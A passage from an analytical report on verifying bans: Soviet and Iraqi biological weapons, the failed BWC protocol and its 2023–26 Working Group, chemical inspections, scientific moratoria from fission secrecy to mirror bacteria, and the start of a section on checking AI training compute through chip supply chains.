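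The West learned the scale of the programme only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States used his information to press Mikhail Gorbachev for access, and a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At one site, a scientist told the visitors that his institute worked with smallpox, but his superiors then denied it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992.

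President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an offensive programme, ordered it stopped, and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. Western teams visited several more civilian sites, and Russian teams visited sites including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The process broke down in the mid-1990s because the two sides could not agree on access to military laboratories.

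No foreign inspectors have entered Russia's three main military biological institutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says it is still very uncertain whether Russia dismantled what it inherited from the Soviet Union. The US government has said since 2021 that Russia has an active offensive programme, which Moscow denies. Satellite photographs show new laboratory buildings at one of the institutes, but a defensive laboratory would need similar buildings.

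### Why Moscow cheated

The lack of inspections made the Soviet programme easier to hide. But the United States could have hidden one too, and there is no good evidence that it did, apart from small lapses like the toxin the CIA kept. Moscow also faced almost no consequences when the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak aroused suspicion, so better detection might have changed little unless other governments had been willing to act on what they found.

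Another explanation is that Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). They think the Soviet Union may have greatly expanded its anthrax production because officials wrongly believed the United States was producing anthrax weapons, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

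American deception may have reinforced a Soviet suspicion that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. In the late 1960s the US government ran a disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake".

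A small extension of the model shows why suspecting a rival of cheating matters. Suppose a party that complies while its rival secretly cheats gets 0 per period, and each gets P = 1 if both cheat. With the base values and a 20% chance of detection, compliance is worth 30 against an honest rival, and cheating about 24.3. Against a rival that always cheats, compliance is worth 0 and cheating 10. If the party never learns which kind of rival it has, it should comply only if it thinks the chance that the rival is cheating is below about 36%. Even if its own cheating were certain to be detected, it would cheat if it thought the chance that the rival was cheating was above about 62%.

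Inspections might therefore have reassured Moscow about the United States as well as exposing Soviet cheating. But Soviet officials did little to test their belief that the American programme was still running. In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek toured former American weapons sites. He later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme was over, but that military colleagues still wanted to report that it continued. Soviet suspicion may have begun as an honest mistake and survived because it justified the Soviet programme.

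Many people in the Soviet Union had an interest in justifying the secret weapons programme. Soviet genetics had fallen badly behind after decades of political interference, and weapons work brought biologists money, equipment and new institutes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist, helped persuade the leadership that the country needed the new biotechnology for military reasons. The army also gained a weapon that the United States appeared to have abandoned.

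Bureaucratic interest explains particularly well why the Soviet programme was hard to stop. Alibek says that when he drafted a 1990 decree to end Biopreparat's weapons work, his superior added a paragraph requiring it to keep its facilities ready for production. Alibek has reasons to present himself favourably, and Russia has not opened the military archives that could confirm his account. But bureaucratic interest alone cannot explain the original decision, because the American programme also had scientists and officers who wanted to keep it, and Nixon overruled them.

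The norm against biological weapons led the Soviet government to lie about its programme but did not stop the work. Scientists in a closed system could not easily object, and their superiors could tell them that the Americans were doing the same.

The most plausible account combines these causes. Soviet leaders saw a possible military gain and distrusted the United States. The organisations that benefited from the programme encouraged both views, and weak monitoring allowed it to continue. How much each cause contributed is less clear, because most of the documents that would show what the leaders believed in the early 1970s are still secret.

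The case also weakens the claim that states forgo biological weapons because they have little military use. The two superpowers had similar science and large nuclear arsenals, yet they made opposite decisions. Alibek says Soviet planners meant contagious agents such as smallpox for distant targets, which would keep the disease away from their own troops, at least at first. How useful the weapons are depends on a government's plans and alternatives, and can change with technology. Still, no state is known to have used them on a large scale in war since Japan in the 1940s, so their practical value may have been much lower than the Soviet investment suggests.

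### Four years of inspections in Iraq

Iraq had fewer alternatives to biological weapons than the superpowers did. It signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire terms required it to. Its main biological weapons effort began in the mid-1980s, during the war with Iran, and by January 1991 Iraq had filled 25 missile warheads and about 160 bombs with anthrax bacteria, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin.

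UN inspectors began searching for the programme that summer. Iraq at first admitted only to a small amount of military research and said that Al Hakam, its main production site, made animal feed. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, take samples, interview staff and demand documents, and the Security Council kept sanctions in place. Even so, the inspectors could not quickly prove that Iraq was hiding a larger programme.

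UN inspectors made progress by comparing Iraq's account with records from foreign suppliers. Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, mostly in 1988, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. It could not account for much of this material. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It admitted to filling weapons with these agents and handed over many more documents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August.

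The inspectors destroyed Al Hakam in 1996. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, which left the inspectors none to count and made Iraq's later denials hard to verify. The inspectors exposed the programme, but they needed more than four years and the help of trade records and a defector, even with powers that no state would accept in an ordinary treaty.

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

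The revelations about Iraq and the Soviet Union convinced many governments that the treaty needed its own inspectors. From 1995 a group open to all members negotiated a legally binding addition, or protocol. By 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages.

Under the draft, states would have had to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much to show. A member could also have requested a short-notice investigation of a suspicious facility, declared or not. The investigation would have gone ahead if a majority of the organisation's executive council approved.

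The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a serious cheater and could give false assurance. A state could clean a laboratory in two weeks, or not declare it. Washington also said that foreign inspectors could learn how the United States planned to defend against biological attacks, and that companies could lose trade secrets. The American drug industry was already uneasy after the Russian visits to Pfizer.

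The point about false assurance is correct but limited, because inspections can deter cheating even when they provide little reassurance. Suppose other governments think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and visits have a 20% chance of exposing a cheater in a given year. A year without findings should lower their suspicion only to about 8%, so they would be wrong to treat the state as innocent. Yet the same 20% chance of exposure would be enough to deter cheating in the base example, where the threshold was 11%.

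False alarms are a more serious problem. If visits also cast suspicion on 5% of innocent states, only about 31% of the states under suspicion would be cheating. A vaccine plant with poor records could cause an international crisis. Inspectors would need a way to resolve doubts, such as repeat visits, but more access would increase the risk to legitimate secrets.

Supporters replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating harder and riskier by forcing a cheating state to lie in its declarations and keep the lie consistent for years. Hosts could cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms, and trial visits in several countries suggested that these measures could protect commercial secrets. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had helped to weaken the provisions for visits, which the US government then criticised as too weak.

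The biodefence objection gained some force that September, when journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet and a small production plant from commercial parts. Officials said that both projects were for defence. Inspectors might have accepted this, but Washington would probably not have believed a rival that said the same about similar projects. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without agreement.

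The protocol probably would not have exposed another Soviet programme on its own. It would have given defectors and intelligence agencies somewhere to report their suspicions, but a majority of the council would have had to approve an investigation. The American argument was a better reason to avoid relying on the protocol than to reject it.

### How chemical weapons inspections compare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also forbids weapons by purpose, but adds lists of chemicals and amounts that states must declare. Its enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out more than 200 inspections of civilian industry a year. A member government can also request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, though none ever has. Such an inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive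 council objected.

Chemistry is dual-use too, but it is easier to check than biology. A military attack usually takes tonnes of a chemical agent, and a hidden gram cannot multiply into a stockpile. The chemical industry helped design the inspections and largely supported them. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

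The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well with weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons.

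Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile of chemical weapons. The next year an attacker used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The OPCW confirmed what the agent was but did not say who was responsible. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list Novichoks at the time, but it already banned them as weapons because it prohibits any toxic chemical intended for that purpose.

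These breaches suggest that inspections cannot force a determined government to comply, even with much better access than the biological protocol would have given. But the inspection system did make it possible to challenge Syria's declarations, and it gave investigators a legal basis for taking samples. The biological treaty has never had a comparable system, so its members must rely much more on national intelligence and defectors.

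### The Working Group of 2023–26

After 2001 the members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2022 they created a Working Group with 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. The group can adopt its report only by consensus, so any member can block the report.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends setting up another working group on compliance and verification. The new group would develop "concrete" measures, possibly including legally binding ones. It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, ways to investigate accusations quickly, and whether to create a permanent organisation. It would also have to weigh the effects on national security and trade secrets. Members could test possible measures voluntarily in the meantime.

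The October 2025 draft would have sent the new group's results to the review conference due in 2032. In August 2026 the Working Group's chairman, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, suggested finding ways for the next conference, in 2027, to put some decisions into effect immediately, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Even so, the draft leaves the main choices about verification to later talks.

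Members also disagree about what those talks should cover. In February 2026 the United States wanted them to focus on the treaty's bans on having biological weapons and its requirement to destroy them. Other countries wanted to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to verify the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Countries also disagreed on whether every verification measure had to be legally binding, CBW Events reported.

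A mixed system might be easier to agree on, but voluntary measures have a poor record. Annual declarations began in 1987, but only about half of members usually submit them. The Soviet Union took part while its weapons programme continued. The draft offers training and technical help to states that struggle with the forms. This would address the lack of capacity that Chayes and Chayes describe, but would do little about a government that knowingly files a false declaration.

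| | BWC now | Rejected 2001 protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Working Group's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual, but not legally required | Compulsory for specified facilities | Compulsory for weapons and specified chemicals | More help with existing declarations; compulsory ones left to later talks |
| Routine visits | None | Random visits to declared sites | Regular inspections of declared sites | Left to later talks |
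| Investigating an accusation | Security Council, subject to veto | On request, if a council majority approved | On request, unless three-quarters of the council object | Left to later talks |
| Permanent staff | Four | A new inspection organisation | About 500 | Seven proposed in October 2025; number later left open |

By the end of the August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the report's text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That included almost all the points on what the verification talks might cover. The percentage doesn't measure how hard the remaining issues are. The agreed text also isn't binding, because members accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later agree on the whole report.

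The biggest remaining disputes were about transfer controls and whether annual meetings should be able to take decisions between review conferences. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says transfer controls remained deeply contested. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

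The final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. At the start of December, the working group had still not adopted the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reported that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of suspected attacks but would be a weak basis for inspecting secret laboratories.

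The United States has also promoted the use of AI to verify the ban. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead work on such a system. At the August 2026 session, American and German speakers presented ways to use AI in carrying out the treaty, but the UNODA programme described some of these uses as longer-term and dependent on better models and more data. Software might spot an inconsistency in purchases or declarations, like the one trade records revealed in Iraq, sooner than a human analyst would, but it could not give anyone the right to enter the laboratory.

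## Do scientists keep their own moratoria?

No inspectors check whether biologists keep an agreement to pause an experiment, but some of these moratoria have held without a known breach. One reason may be that academic scientists gain little from a result they cannot publish, so they rarely keep a breach secret for long. But by the time colleagues read about a breach in a journal, it is too late to prevent it.

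| Case | Who asked | What they wanted stopped | Who could see a breach | What a breach cost | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | The physicist Leo Szilard, later an American committee | Publication of results that could lead to a bomb | Every reader of the journals | Almost nothing at first | A few weeks in 1939; from 1940, until the end of the war |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A committee of leading American biologists | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Colleagues and journals | Standing in the profession | Seven months, with no known breach |
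| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | The researchers themselves, under public pressure | Work that could help bird flu spread between mammals | A few rival laboratories and their funders | Standing, and perhaps funding | One year, with no known breach |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | The US government | Federal funding for certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | The funding agency | The grant | Three years, with exemptions and one disputed case |
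| Germline editing, since 2015 | Scientific meetings and national regulators | Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | Colleagues and clinic staff | No international penalty; prison in China | Three years |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | 38 scientists | Creating a living mirror-image cell | Colleagues, funders and suppliers | US federal grants; elsewhere mainly standing | No known breach, but nobody can make one yet |

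### The physicists' secret

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might keep such results out of the journals. The next month, Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

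Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing and asked an American journal to hold back their papers. British physicists were willing to cooperate, but Joliot refused in April. He said the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work. His team then published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split nucleus, enough to make a chain reaction look likely. Within days, two German physicists told their country's War Office that a new kind of explosive might be possible.

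Joliot was racing for credit and had no assurance that everyone else would stay silent. His refusal was enough to end the plan, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

War made secrecy easier to organise. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the US National Research Council to set up a committee, and editors sent it papers on fission before printing them. The committee could not force authors to wait, but most did, and some papers came out only in 1946. These carried their original submission dates, so the authors kept their claim to have been first.

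But readers can notice when a subject disappears from the journals. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked for reactions to his own work on fission and found that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already sent reports on the British project, so it is uncertain how much his letter mattered. The American physicists had held back only publication, and their research sped up.

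### Two pauses with no known breach

In July 1974 a committee chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists everywhere to postpone the two kinds of gene-splicing experiment in the table. The committee's members were giving something up too, and Berg had already put off one of his own experiments after colleagues worried that it might create a cancer risk.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with a system that required stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, though they continued to defer the most dangerous ones. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, was among those who by then thought the danger was exaggerated.

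The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. Institutions that do such work with NIH funding must follow them (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

Scientists did not always follow the longer-lasting rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used biological material that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work. Three years later Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost federal grants. In both cases the scientists were pursuing a medical advance, and waiting could have let someone else achieve it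 first.

The norm also restrained only the laboratories that shared it. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme, and the organisers had left such weapons off the agenda.

The influenza pause began after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to withhold details. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both men, announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended to a year. They ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules, but researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer.

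Fouchier and Kawaoka did not have to give up their main discovery to join the pause, because they had already finished those experiments. Both papers appeared in 2012 after the board changed its advice. The signatories also said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work. They may have expected a voluntary pause to help them avoid a permanent ban.

Senior NIH officials had publicly defended the research before the pause began. Wain-Hobson (2026) argues in a critical essay, *The Fauci factor*, that this discouraged other virologists from objecting. The essay discusses a 2012 article by Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute that funds work on infectious diseases. Fauci thought the benefits outweighed the risks because a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory. He also said supporters had a responsibility to answer the public's concerns, even if that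 delayed important experiments.

### The funding pause and the Wuhan grant

The next pause came from the government in October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The pause at first halted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten, leaving eight influenza and three MERS projects on hold, and lifted the pause in December 2017.

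From then on, a panel in the health department was supposed to review the riskiest proposals. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. NIH and other funders decided which projects the panel saw. A 2024 policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed review, but it left that choice with the funders. President Trump ordered the policy replaced on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

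The main dispute about compliance with the 2014 pause concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered some of its planned experiments. According to The Intercept (2021), EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that his hybrid viruses differed significantly from the SARS virus, which was already known to infect people.

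An NIH committee let the experiments proceed on the condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid virus grew much better than its parent. NIH later described the condition as an extra precaution. But the agency's notes show that Daszak had suggested the wording, and The Intercept concluded that NIH and EcoHealth had worked together to evade further oversight.

Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, says this led critics to dispute testimony by Fauci and Daszak that the pause did not apply. The mouse results do not settle whether the pause applied, because that depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand. EcoHealth had also asked for and received permission, so it did not breach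 the pause in secret. The better criticism is that NIH was interpreting the rule for a project it had chosen to fund.

In January 2025, the government barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, citing failures in reporting and oversight. None of this shows where Covid-19 came from. According to NIH, the viruses in the funded experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it.

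### Which projects belong on the list?

The May 2025 order directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and to end funding for such work by foreign researchers in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave grant recipients until 30 June to search their own projects for such work. NIH then had to decide which projects met the definition, and its staff disagreed.

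According to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the infectious-disease institute identified projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then cut the list to those they judged did. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

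Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. It cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added to the suspensions nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe. Many of the suspended projects studied how the bacterium resists drugs, and some aimed to weaken it. Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

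Other critics complained that the list was too short. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that officials responsible for virology had "nullified" the order by leaving out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. The final list included almost no virology.

Both complaints may be right. The definition included work that makes a microbe resistant to treatment, which could describe a routine tuberculosis study. It also covered only work that could have significant consequences for society, so an official who wanted to spare a virus project could argue that the project didn't meet that condition. The broad wording left a lot to the judgement of staff, who had their own views about the ban.

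### The policy of July 2026

The White House missed its deadline of September 2025 for a permanent policy. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and appeared on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by a test with two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these seven outcomes:

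- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to farming. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new test can apply to any biological agent, including undiscovered ones.

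A project counts as "potential" dangerous research if experts would see a non-trivial likelihood, not just a technical possibility, that it could produce one of the seven outcomes. Such a project can still get funding after a review. The researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess the risks and benefits and propose safeguards. A single federal review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

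Every applicant for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the work falls into either category, and an official at the institution must certify the application. A researcher whose funded work unexpectedly meets the full definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous.

If an audit always exposed a false statement, a 25% chance of being audited would be well above the 11% needed in the base example of the compliance inequality. But the policy allows fewer audits, and auditors have to interpret the same broad definition.

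A violation can cost the researcher and the institution their current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. A false certification could also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch their own staff, and a reason to discourage harmless research that might attract an investigation.

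The ban does not cover privately funded research of this kind, though institutions that take federal funds must report it. Stopping all such work would take new legislation, according to a footnote in the policy. Designing a virus on a computer is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Agencies can request a faster review for public health emergencies and work critical to national security.

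NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the projects NIH had already flagged will stay paused until the agencies issue guidance and create the review body. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The earlier deadline fell in mid-November, but neither the guidance nor the review body seems to have appeared by the start of December.

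### The case against the bans

Researchers who oppose the policy argue that it could leave the world less prepared for a pandemic. Knowing which changes make a virus more dangerous might help health officials recognise a threatening strain early, and knowing how microbes resist drugs might help scientists design better drugs. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories could impede responses to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

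The infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another review committee would fill. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* had similarly said that the research paused in 2025 was already under close scrutiny.

Simon Wain-Hobson, the virologist who wrote the Fauci essay, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). In *More tedium to call out* (2026), he argues that the bird flu experiments did not help anyone predict the next pandemic, which a coronavirus caused, and that nobody had properly weighed their risks and benefits before publication. Prediction is a demanding test, because research can help with vaccines or surveillance without predicting which virus comes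 next. But he is right that supporters have rarely shown how much a particular risky experiment improved preparedness.

The tuberculosis suspensions are the best evidence that broad bans do harm. The disease kills more than a million people a year, and the suspended studies carried little obvious risk of a pandemic. But the suspensions do not show that health officials need the few experiments that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily. The policy allows work on essential medical products, so its effect depends largely on how narrowly the reviewers apply its definition.

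### The birth of edited babies

In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines already prohibited such pregnancies. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, although his colleagues had a chance to stop him. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year.

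Several American scientists had known or suspected what He Jiankui was planning. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of a pregnancy months before the announcement and objected in an email, but stayed on as an adviser to one of He's companies. Others said they had urged He to stop. None raised a public alarm. Some thought the information was confidential, and there was no international body to tell. Chinese investigators said He had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision.

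He Jiankui was punished severely, but only after the births. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made such work a specific crime. A rule that relied on professional standing did not deter him, apparently because he expected admiration, but a clear threat of prison might have.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on gene editing that children would inherit. Three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium in 2025. By then, American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing. They said they would establish its safety before trying to create a baby, but private investment let them get around the limits on federal funding.

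### Mirror bacteria

The call for restraint on mirror life came at a much earlier stage of research. Proteins, DNA and many other molecules have a mirror-image form that natural organisms do not use. Chemists can already make some of these mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium built entirely from them might escape immune systems and natural predators, and could spread through people, animals and plants.

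In 2018, 80 or 90 synthetic biologists discussed creating mirror cells at a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation. John Glass, a participant, recalled in DeMarco (2025), *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, that nobody there thought it was a bad idea. The foundation then funded several groups to begin the work.

By December 2024 Glass and other leading researchers had changed their minds. They were among the 38 scientists who warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the group included Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create mirror life.

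Support has since grown. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and scientists have met to discuss the subject in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have long defended gain-of-function research, concluded in June 2026 that creating mirror organisms does not meet their own criteria for risky work. The July policy went further than an appeal and included mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding.

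Most open disagreement is about how dangerous mirror life is and which research to restrict. British government advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium's structure might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror molecules, argues that living mirror cells are still remote and that fear of them should not stop useful chemistry. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also supports allowing useful molecules, but calls for global rules and for screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* reports that there is no established method for deciding which preparatory steps to restrict.

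RAND proposed in July 2026 that the United States seek collective restraint with the other scientific powers, especially China. A summary in Homeland Security News Wire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that someone might still create mirror life because they reject the scientific concerns or believe it would make a controllable weapon. So far, most scientists have given up little by holding back. DeMarco reports estimates that the first mirror microbe would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars to create.

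### Were the successful pauses just cheap?

The two pauses with no known breach were short and took place in fields where people knew one another and relied heavily on NIH funding. The norms view predicts that such pauses will succeed, because colleagues can notice a breach and punish it. But scientists also give up little during a short pause.

Suppose an experiment is worth 100 to the scientist who does it first and nothing to anyone who does it later. If each year of delay reduces the experiment's remaining value by a tenth, and every rival waits too, the scientist loses about 6 from a seven-month pause, 10 from a one-year pause, 27 from a three-year pause, and all 100 from a permanent ban.

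If five laboratories refuse to join a one-year pause, and each has an independent 10% chance of finishing first during that year, waiting is worth only about 53 to the scientist, and the loss from waiting rises from 10 to 47. Damage to reputation worth 20 would be enough to deter the scientist from breaking the pause if everybody joined, but not if those five stayed out. The numbers are invented, but the example may help explain why Joliot's refusal ended Szilard's plan and why the influenza researchers needed both leading teams to sign.

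Scientists do not keep moratoria only because they lose little by doing so. Berg postponed his experiment before any formal moratorium existed, and some mirror-life researchers gave up a goal they had worked towards for years. No funder was threatening to punish them. In both cases other scientists had persuaded them that the work might be dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint came from the norm and how much from fear of a shared disaster.

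One main funder helps a moratorium only if it wants to enforce it. NIH could have stopped the Wuhan experiments by refusing to fund them, but it accepted the argument that the pause did not cover them. Private money weakens even a determined funder's control over research, as it may in embryo editing. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a pause in AI research would depend much less on a public agency.

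Six cases are too few to separate the effects of a pause's length, how much scientists give up by pausing, and the number of laboratories, especially since all three usually rise together. It would be more informative if scientists kept a long moratorium on work that many of them could do and profit from. The ban on edited babies comes closest, but He Jiankui broke it within three years. Mirror bacteria may provide a better test if the technology becomes cheap, because scientists other than those who gave up the goal in 2024 may then be able to make them.

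## Could limits on AI training be checked?

To train an AI model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Researchers measure this work, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Answering a question with the finished model, known as inference, takes far less compute than training it. Training a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for several months. Governments could therefore agree to ban training runs above a certain size, if each could find out what the others' chips were doing.

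AI chips have some of the properties that make fissile material easy to monitor. They are hard to make, few companies can supply them, and inspectors can count them. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is from its radiation, and they can't tell from looking at a chip whether it was used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. In that respect a computing cluster is more like a fermenter, which can be used to brew beer or grow anthrax. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence, places AI clusters between fermenters and missile silos in how easy they are to monitor.

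The number of chips needed for a given AI result falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb will be about the same in ten years as it is now.

### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, identifies several chokepoints in the supply of AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging process used for frontier AI chips. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and each of its machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an opinion article in Mint.

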